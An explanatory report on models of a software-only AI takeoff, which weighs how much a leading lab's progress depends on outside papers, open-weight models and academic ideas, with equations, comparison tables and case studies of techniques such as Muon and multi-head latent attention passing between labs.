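# How much a leading AI lab depends on outside research, and how much losing it would slow a secret software-only takeoff

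## How takeoff models turn research into AI progress

A software-only takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software very quickly, perhaps at an accelerating rate, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Forecasters often picture this happening inside a single company, where a leading lab hands its research over to its own models, keeps the results secret and pulls ahead of everyone else. At present, though, labs also read published papers, study models that other organisations give away, and hire each other's staff. Whether a forecast for the whole field applies to one lab working in secret depends on how much of the lab's progress comes from these outside sources and how much slower it would move without them. The forecasts use a measure of AI progress that excludes hardware, and an equation that relates this measure to research.

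### Progress without more chips

A developer can build a stronger model by training it with more computing power ("compute"), or by using better methods and data with the same compute. Researchers call gains from better methods and data algorithmic progress (some prefer "software progress") and measure them by the compute they save. If a lab can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its software has become three times as good.

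*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one measure of algorithmic progress, the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is the compute a lab actually uses multiplied by its efficiency gain. A lab that trains with three times the compute and four times the efficiency gets the result that would have taken twelve times the compute with the old methods. If the hardware stays fixed, nearly all further growth in effective compute has to come from software.

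Nobody outside the labs knows the pace well. The newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because labs seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and because tests of ability become too easy for new models before they can show a long trend. The GPT-2 figure is lower at least partly because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

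### AI research by AI

Today human researchers, with growing help from AI, produce these gains. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop that forms as AI takes over the work. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. So much of the discussion concerns software alone because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to wait years for factories.

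Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. The companies now employ thousands. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development work that AI handled without close human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

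The loop can exist without being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues made a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the strength needed, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

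### The equation

Takeoff models usually compress all this into one line, which they borrow from economists' work on growth in ordinary technology:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta \, R^{\lambda} \, S^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which software quality, $S$, improves. $S$ measures how much useful AI work a given amount of compute yields. $R$ is research input, the combined effect of researchers' work (human or automated) and the compute they use for experiments. The constant $\delta$ only sets the units.

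The exponent $\lambda$, usually below 1, is the parallel-work penalty. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it takes four times the research to go twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ stands for ideas getting harder to find. To see its effect, divide both sides by $S$, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

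$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta \, R^{\lambda} \, S^{-\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, software that has become four times as good grows only half as fast, in percentage terms, from the same research.

Suppose now that research input keeps growing and software improves at a steady percentage rate. The right side has to stay constant, so the rise in $R^{\lambda}$ must exactly offset the fall in $S^{-\beta}$. That happens when $\lambda$ times the growth rate of $R$ equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of $S$. Rearranging gives:

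$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } S}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. People estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of cumulative research input. If a field's cumulative research input doubled every year and its software quality doubled every six months, $r$ would be 2.

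Then close the loop. With fixed hardware and full automation, the amount of AI research labour equals the compute available multiplied by the software's efficiency, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it. In the simplest case $R$ therefore rises in step with $S$. Put $S$ in place of $R$ and the growth rate becomes a constant times $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, better software means faster growth. If it falls short, each improvement slows the next. The dividing line is $r = 1$. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for $1 + \lambda - \beta$. His dividing line is also 1, but his other values do not match the ones here.)

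A toy example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the threshold easier to see. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same chips run two AI researchers, then four, then eight. In the fading case each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last; in the accelerating case it needs one and a half times as many. Continuing the pattern to a fourth doubling gives:

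| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fading) | Months (fading) | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the fading case. The fading case corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.63 and the accelerating case to about 1.7. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, which is impossible; physical limits would eventually lower $r$.

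Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought supposes that software doubles in one month when full automation arrives and that $r$ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With $r$ at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. These figures leave out the parallel-work penalty, $\lambda$, which doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down, since that depends on $r$, but does make the change more gradual. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $r$ still at 3, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last.

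The equation leaves out some important factors. Experiments need compute as well as researchers. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the number of experiments they can run does not, $R$ less than doubles, and the $r$ needed for acceleration rises. A lab whose research input grows only half as fast as its software would need an $r$ above 2 to accelerate. Better software has the opposite effect, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this compute bottleneck mixed. The equation also omits training runs, which can take three months or more.

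The historical record is also a problem because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's newsletter cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as compute-efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas in bigger training runs. A model that attributes all of it to research would set $r$ too high for the period after hardware stops growing.

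$S$ also combines two kinds of progress in one number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency (more research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do) from capability (a larger share of research tasks that AI can do at all). Efficiency can't always replace capability. If it could, enough first-year computer science students would outdo the best AI researcher alive. By convention, Forethought counts a capability gain as one doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the algebra simple, but $S$ then doesn't distinguish a trick that reduces the compute needed to run a model from an idea that opens up a new kind of training.

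### When a lab goes internal

So far the equation could describe a lab, a country or the whole world. The secret takeoff concerns a lab whose progress has "gone internal", meaning that only its own staff and systems use its strongest models, and it does not publish the methods behind them. These two conditions don't always occur together, since a company can sell access to a model without explaining how it trained it.

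Companies commonly use strong models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and that some models may stay inside a company for their whole lifetime. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model until it had safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By August it had a stronger "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is a fairly weak precedent for a secret takeoff, because Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not mean to release, and because Model 2 was a smaller jump than Mythos had been.

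A deliberate policy of keeping models internal would be a bigger step. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills also reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills did not report any decision. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that the company might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

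Researchers have also given reasons besides safety for labs to keep models internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of leading labs. Twenty clearly addressed whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The most common reason for secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers pointed to scarce compute, because chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth a million dollars of researchers' salaries, in which case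 selling it to customers looks like a poor use.

Labs also have financial reasons to release their models. They need revenue and investors, and holding a model back is expensive, so one startup founder in the study thought people overestimate the odds of secrecy. Another participant described a compromise in which a lab keeps its big model private and sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, all before 2026, so the proportions are a rough guide at best. The participants' reasons deserve more weight, and the compute argument in particular gets stronger as AI gets better at research.

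A lab that stops publishing can still read what others publish. But less outside research reaches it if several leading labs stop publishing at once, or if it seals itself off to protect what it has. The equation does not show how much the lab would lose, because $R$ is a single quantity that does not distinguish who did the research.

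## Counting the world's research as one input

Since $R$ carries no name, a modeller can fill it with one company's research or with everybody's. Most have used everybody's, because the public record of AI progress mixes the work of many organisations. The result is a pooled-world model, which treats all the world's AI research as one input feeding one level of software quality. For a world of $n$ labs, where $R_1$ is the research that lab 1 does and so on, the takeoff equation becomes:

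$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta \, (R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n)^{\lambda} \, S^{1-\beta}$$

Because of the sum in brackets, a result counts the same whichever lab found it. Because $S$ has no subscript, every lab always has the same software, as if each discovery reached all labs immediately.

To describe a single lab, call it lab $i$ and give it a software level of its own. Write $R_{\text{out}}$ for the research that everyone else does, and $\omega$ for the fraction of it that reaches the lab in usable form:

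$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = \delta \, (R_i + \omega R_{\text{out}})^{\lambda} \, S_i^{1-\beta}$$

If $\omega$ is 1 and all labs start level, the formula describes the pooled world. If $\omega$ is 0, the lab is cut off and keeps its existing software, but only its own research can improve it. The outside share, $s$, is the fraction of the bracket that comes from outside. As an invented example, if a lab does 20 units of research, others do 100, and 40% of their research reaches it, the lab's input is 60 and its outside share is two thirds. The formula is crude because it treats outside ideas as direct replacements for inside ones, but it is good enough for sorting the published models.

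The models can be sorted by whose research the modellers measured to get their parameters and whose takeoff they then simulate. A model that uses the whole world for both is at least consistent, although it gives no forecast for any particular company. If the modellers measure the world's research but simulate one company, they credit that company with research that other people did.

### One developer at the field's pace

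A mismatch of this kind runs through Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They simulate a developer that has put ASARA, their name for AI that can fully automate AI research, to work inside the company. The developer's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses to let humans catch up, check safety or assess legal risk. They use the standard equation and spell out what goes into research input:

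$$R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

$L$ is cognitive labour, $C$ is the compute available for experiments, and $b$, $c$ and $d$ set the units. The second equation creates a feedback loop, because labour rises in step with software. In the median case, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Each doubling of software then multiplies the time to the next doubling by $2^{\beta - \lambda\alpha} = 2^{-0.05} \approx 0.97$, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

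Davidson and Houlden count only labour when they calculate returns to research, so their $r$ equals $\lambda\alpha/\beta$, or 1.2. The threshold for accelerating progress is still 1. They also lower $r$ as software nears its ultimate limits, which eventually ends the acceleration.

Their inputs come from different places:

| Quantity | Median value | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Software doubling time before full automation | 3 months | The field's |
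| Speed-up when ASARA arrives | 8 times | The developer's |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 1.2 | The field's, with adjustments |
| Exponent on extra parallel labour, $\lambda\alpha$ | 0.3 | An assumption, the same for either |
| Compute for experiments | Constant | The developer's |
| Distance to the limits of software | 11 tenfold improvements | A property of learning in general |

The starting pace comes from the top two rows. Three months divided by eight is roughly 11 days, which is how long software takes to double once the AI takes over.

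The eightfold speed-up applies to a company. Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as enough AI to replace each human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They cite a survey in which five AI researchers expected this to make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, a fivefold overall speed-up implies a tenfold speed-up in software. The equation gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers contribute a factor of $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and 30 times the thinking speed contributes $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 8 to be cautious, with a range from 2 to 32.

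All of these figures compare a company's research before and after automation. But the three-month doubling describes recent progress at the frontier, which many labs contributed to and all drew on. If the company had been doing a tenth of the research behind that pace, 900 times its own labour would be only 90 times the labour that produced that doubling.

Davidson and Houlden derive their value of $r$ from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments does not grow in their scenario. The scale of the hardware does not grow either, so researchers can no longer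 collect the easy gains that each new scale used to offer. OpenAI's measurement of progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, excludes such gains and gives a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis, so they multiply 3 by 9/16 to get 1.7. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits, which leaves 1.2.

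Each adjustment has an argument behind it, but none converts a figure for a field into a figure for a company. The 1.4 is what a whole field gained when its workforce doubled. Whether one company would gain as much from doubling its own workforce depends partly on how much it had been benefiting from the rest of the field's research.

Davidson and Houlden also measure their results against the whole field's progress. They put the chance at about 60% that a software takeoff would compress more than three years of progress into one, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here is a year at the recent pace of everyone's hardware and software together, so software alone would have to advance by six years of software progress to produce three years of overall progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific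 numbers. Their opening list of limitations covers the assumption of smooth trends, the lack of any detailed mechanism, the uncertain inputs and the fixed compute, but not the developer's possible loss of outside research.

### Models of the whole economy

Davidson's earlier model, in the *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), gives the same answer to both questions. He starts from estimates of the compute needed to train AI that can do practically any cognitive task with 2020 algorithms, then models how quickly the world will reach that much effective compute. He splits the effective compute of the largest training run into spending, computation per dollar, and software efficiency relative to 2020.

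He mainly measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In a simplified example, the stronger system needs a million times the effective compute of the weaker one. If spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and hardware and software efficiency at 40% each, effective compute grows at 110% a year and the gap takes about 13 years to cross.

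The full version adds the feedback from automation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives one production function for all goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. The median takeoff is 3.6 years, provided that full automation of cognitive work arrives before 2100. The model does not represent individual companies, except that someone has to conduct the largest training run, and whoever does has the whole world's software. Davidson says takeoff speed matters partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to reach other countries and companies, and so may leave fewer serious contenders. But software in his model reaches everyone instantly, so the model cannot show how far behind the others would fall.

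Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the world economy. A hypothetical benevolent planner decides each year how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, hardware research and software research. Epoch AI's researchers use a planner to avoid making arbitrary choices about how the AI market works. The software equation has the familiar form, with total research spending in place of $R$.

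The model has one setting for spillovers, called the R&D wedge. If the wedge is 2, the planner decides as though each dollar of research had half its true effect, and therefore spends too little. This mimics a company that pays for all of its research but shares the benefit with rivals who use the results. The research that is done still raises the single world software level by its full effect. The wedge can therefore represent a company's reluctance to fund ideas that others will use, but not the effect of losing access to outside research. Epoch AI's researchers list the absence of competing labs among the model's significant limitations, and say that it cannot capture, for example, labs' decisions to withhold their capabilities.

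### Models of one lab

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, follows one company, a leading "AGI project" with its own compute and staff. AI first replaces all of the project's coders, then develops "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the median run, better taste alone does not sustain a takeoff, because each doubling of the speed-up from automation would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. Corrections in January 2026 made the forecast dates slightly later and takeoff slightly slower, but the model still follows one company.

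The model counts the project's staff, AI labour and experiment compute as inputs to its research, but not other labs' research. Yet the evidence that sets the model's pace comes from the whole frontier. The date when AI takes over coding comes mostly from extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured across several companies' models. The rate at which research taste improves comes from data on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures. The model therefore uses one project's inputs to explain progress that several labs made while reading each other's work. The mismatch is milder than in Davidson and Houlden's model, because the staff and compute at least belong to the right organisation.

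Whitfill and Wu (2025) go furthest in measuring individual companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their equation gives each firm its own algorithm quality, research compute and labour. They inferred how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute from how each lab's ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose and compute got cheaper.

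The answer depended on how they described an experiment. When they treated all research compute alike, labour could easily replace compute, and a software-only takeoff needed only $r$ above 1. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run near the size of the largest models, labour could hardly replace compute at all. In that case progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider implausible. They did not estimate $r$.

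The paper's equation has no term for one lab learning from another. Taken literally, it doesn't explain where DeepSeek's algorithms came from when the lab entered the data in 2023, and it treats the later improvements as entirely DeepSeek's own work. This has little effect on the paper's estimate if outside ideas raise the productivity of a lab's staff and compute equally, but it would distort the estimate if those ideas mainly reduced the need to hire. The omission would be a bigger problem in forecasting a secret takeoff, because the equation's constant would include all the help that the four labs got from each other and from universities, without separating it out.

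| Model | Parameters measured on | Takeoff considered for | Treatment of outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | The field | The world | Pooled |
| *GATE* | The field | The world | Pooled, with an optional cut in the incentive to invest |
| Forethought | The field | One developer | Credited to the developer |
| AI Futures Project | Frontier trends and one project's inputs | The leading project | Hidden in the measured pace |
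| Whitfill and Wu | Four labs | Any one lab | Hidden in the constant |

### Spillovers between sectors, and private frontiers

Economists can include spillovers in such models. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) let research in one sector raise the productivity of research in another. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Two sectors that would each slow down alone can accelerate together if each helps the other enough. But the model treats all firms within a sector as one. The same mathematics could describe companies instead of sectors, with each link representing how much of one lab's research another can use. Someone would have to estimate the strength of every link, which is much harder between secretive companies than between software and chips.

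Gan's November 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs, each with a private frontier that only its own research advances. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. With a larger share, a lab sooner reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain and has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Gan uses numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which labs that spend half their compute on research get through the takeoff in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. The takeoff is not software-only, since compute doubles every six months.

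Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all three work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a risk that it bears in full. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. They put 0.06% of their compute into research, and the takeoff takes 69 months.

Sharing everything slows progress in Gan's model entirely because of its effect on incentives. The input to the shared frontier is the average of the three labs' research shares, so three labs that each spend half their compute on research move the frontier exactly as fast as each would have moved its own, and none gains from the others' ideas. Averaging was meant to isolate the effect on incentives, but it also removes the benefit of outside ideas, which is what a cut-off lab would lose. If the shares are added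 instead, Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months rather than 18, with each lab still spending half its compute on research.

Gan notes that real publication falls short of this ideal. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start, and they withhold some of their research. What they do publish also reaches foreign rivals. A realistic $\omega$ would therefore lie between the private frontiers and the shared one, but Gan works out only those two cases.

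### Why modellers pool, and where it goes wrong

Pooling all research lets a modeller estimate a whole field's inputs and progress from published papers and public benchmarks. Studying labs one by one requires guesswork, because they rarely say how they divide their staff and compute. Whitfill and Wu, for example, took headcounts from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees, and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Pooling also means the modeller doesn't have to predict who will compete with whom, which was Epoch AI's reason for using a planner.

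There is a better argument too, which comes out of the algebra. Suppose the outside share $s$ stays constant. The bracket $R_i + \omega R_{\text{out}}$ then always equals $R_i/(1-s)$, and the lab's equation becomes:

$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = \frac{\delta}{(1-s)^{\lambda}} \, R_i^{\lambda} \, S_i^{1-\beta}$$

This is the same equation as for a lab working alone, but with a larger constant. A modeller who ignored outside research and fitted the constant to the lab's past would still forecast correctly, as long as the rest of the field kept growing in proportion to the lab.

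Several companies may automate their research within a few months of each other and keep learning from one another, in which case the field's pace is a fair guide to each company's. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers at the AI Futures Project, does not expect any company to get as far ahead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027* does. Ideas also leak through staff who change jobs and researchers who study rivals' products, which keeps the labs closer together than their official policies would suggest.

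But leaks have to be fast relative to progress to be useful, and progress in a takeoff is very fast. At the median starting pace in Davidson and Houlden's model, the leader's software doubles about eight times in three months, becoming about 250 times better. An idea that takes that long to leak may be of little use to the leader's rivals, or to the leader if it leaked from them.

The assumption of a constant share also fails in the case that worries people most, where one lab automates its research in secret before anyone else does. Suppose the invented lab, with 20 units of its own research and 40 usable units from outside, multiplies its own labour by 900. It then has 18,000 units of its own, plus the 40 from outside if it can still read them. A modeller who applies the speed-up to the field's pace in effect multiplies all 60 units and credits the lab with 54,000.

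By this count, most of the error comes from treating outsiders as if they had been automated too, and surprisingly little comes from secrecy. Even with access to every journal and rival's paper, the lab would have had only 18,040 units. But the count covers only labour and leaves out the experiments that outsiders run on their own computers. It also assumes that the lab's AI could have come up with whatever the outsiders found. If some of the outsiders' 40 units were ideas the lab would not have had, or results from experiments it could not have run, losing them would slow the lab more than the arithmetic suggests. Pooled data cannot show how much more, because they do not record which lab used whose ideas.

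## Papers, open models and academic ideas as sources for a lab

Labs' technical reports offer some evidence of how they use outside research, because researchers usually credit the work they borrowed. Readers can use these credits to trace a technique from its first publication into a large model. The record is incomplete for the leading closed labs, which publish little about their best models, but it does show how outside ideas reach a lab and how much work the lab must then do to use them.

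### Spillovers and their lookalikes

A research spillover is a benefit that one organisation's research gives to another that did not pay for it. For example, OpenAI gets a spillover when it uses a faster way to run a model that Stanford researchers published. Economists find that spillovers between companies are common. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites one estimate that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

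Unlike a lab that reads a published paper, a lab that recruits a rival's researcher pays a salary for what that person knows, so at least part of the benefit has a price.

When two groups find the same idea independently, it can also look as if one learned it from the other. In early 2025 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI fixed a weakness in a training method called Muon. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that others were making similar fixes at the same time. Moonshot would still have had its fix if it had been unable to read the others' work.

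A lab can also learn only that something is possible, for instance from a rival's product launch. This is still a spillover, but the lab has to work out the method itself.

A lab cut off from outside research keeps the ideas that are already public but loses the new papers, models and code that outsiders release every month. Every leading lab uses outside ideas, but many of those ideas are old, so the damage from a cut-off depends on how much the lab needs ideas that outsiders have not yet published.

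### A paper from another company

A neural network processes its input in layers. In early designs, each layer passed on only its own output, and very deep networks were hard to train. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published a design for image recognition in which each layer adds its output to its input, so information can pass straight through the network. Google researchers included these residual connections in the Transformer in June 2017, and language models have used them since.

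OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both have a "residual stream", the running total that every layer adds to. OpenAI's researchers cite papers for most other parts of the design but none for this one, presumably because everyone in the field takes it for granted. Counting citations would therefore understate how much a lab depends on outside research, because it would miss old ideas like this one.

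Other companies have since extended Microsoft's idea. In September 2024, researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed hyper-connections, which keep several running totals and let the model learn how to mix them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training with hyper-connections often became numerically unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek fixed this by constraining the mixing weights. No weight may be negative, and every row and column of weights must add up to 1, which stops the signal from growing as it passes from layer to layer. DeepSeek used the constrained version in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It got the original design from ByteDance's paper but still had to make it work at scale.

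### Open models and code

Outsiders can often learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because the released files specify the design exactly. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. A revision of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's layout from the configuration file. The model has 93 layers, 24 of which use a form of multi-head latent attention (MLA), a technique that DeepSeek invented. The same paper lists the layout of another very large model, previewed three days after K3's announcement, as undisclosed.

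Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a language model needs as it writes. The model looks back at the earlier text, so it stores a set of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In long documents these numbers take up a lot of the chip's memory. In 2019 Noam Shazeer of Google proposed that all of a model's attention heads, the parallel units that do the looking back, should share one set. This saved memory but made the model worse. In 2023 other Google researchers let small groups of heads share a set, which is the design OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. DeepSeek introduced MLA, which stores a compressed version of the numbers, with its V2 model in May 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this sequence as recovering most of the quality lost in the 2019 design while keeping its low memory use.

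Zhipu AI, another Chinese lab, adopted MLA for GLM-5 in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) compared MLA, which stored 576 numbers per token, with the grouped design, which stored 2,048. MLA did worse on all four tests, scoring 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval, a coding test. The trouble came from combining it with Muon, which adjusted the parameters of all the attention heads as one block. When the researchers applied Muon to each head separately, MLA's coding score rose to 36.7, and they judged the two designs about equal overall. They also changed the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit a particular Nvidia chip.

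GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which limits a model's attention to the parts of the earlier text that seem relevant. DeepSeek released it in September 2025, and Zhipu had it in a 744-billion-parameter model within five months. It helped that Zhipu could add the method to a model it had already trained. The conversion took 20 billion tokens of extra training, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used.

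Leading closed labs also take in outside ideas and pass them on. OpenAI gave each attention head in gpt-oss an extra learned term that lets it pay attention to nothing. OpenAI credits a 2023 blog post by Evan Miller and a paper by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues for similar ideas. DeepSeek used the same technique in V4 and credits both Xiao and OpenAI. Code spreads even more easily than designs. DeepSeek has released a chip-level routine that runs models of V4's type 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good conventional code, and anyone with a similar model can use it without working out how to write it.

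### Academics and independent researchers

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, which treats each block of parameters as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate. Muon became known through a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimiser improved sample efficiency, roughly how much the model learns from each token, by more than 30%. PyTorch, the project behind the most popular software for training neural networks, cites a 35% gain in speed in the contest and about 25% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

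Liu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank further as they trained larger models on more data. Some parameters kept growing throughout training, so the team added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks each parameter slightly at every step. They also rescaled the updates so that parameter blocks of different shapes changed at similar rates. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach the same result. The researchers then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model and released their code.

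Moonshot used a variant of Muon in July 2025 for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for most parts of V4. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses Muon, according to *Tune the Baseline First* (2026). The adopters also made their own choices about how to run it. Moonshot's team had found that increasing the number of steps in Muon's central calculation from five to ten did not improve results, but DeepSeek chose ten anyway, with different settings for the last two.

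It is hard to say how much of this gain came from outside Moonshot. Moonshot would have had nothing to scale up without Jordan's work, but Muon might have remained a good way to train only small models if Moonshot hadn't fixed its problems. The formula $R_i + \omega R_{\text{out}}$ treats inside and outside research as interchangeable, but this gain needed both. If that is common, the outside share $s$ understates the damage from a cut-off, because some of the lab's own research would have nothing to build on.

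Most of the adopters in these examples were behind the frontier. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. Labs that are behind have more to borrow than the leader does, so their reports are an imperfect guide to how much a leading lab would lose without outside research.

### How old the borrowed ideas are

The gpt-oss card is more useful for judging a leader, because OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI credits Google for mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the model runs for each token, and academics for a way of keeping the numbers inside the model in range. It also credits Stanford researchers for FlashAttention, which makes attention run faster and use less memory, and a small group outside the big labs for YaRN, which extends a model to handle longer text. All the outside ideas it credits for the architecture were public by the end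 of 2023, 19 months before it released the models. A lab that stopped reading outside research then could still have built essentially the same architecture.

This probably understates the importance of outside ideas. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and gpt-oss was not its strongest model. Its model card describes the reasoning training only as using techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's o3, so recent outside ideas could have gone into that training. DeepSeek's V4 draws on much newer work. Besides using Muon and hyper-connections, DeepSeek's researchers merged several specialist models into one with a method they credit to papers from 2024 and 2025.

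| Technique | First public | Adopted in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Microsoft, December 2015 | Google's Transformer, June 2017 | 18 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 months |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |

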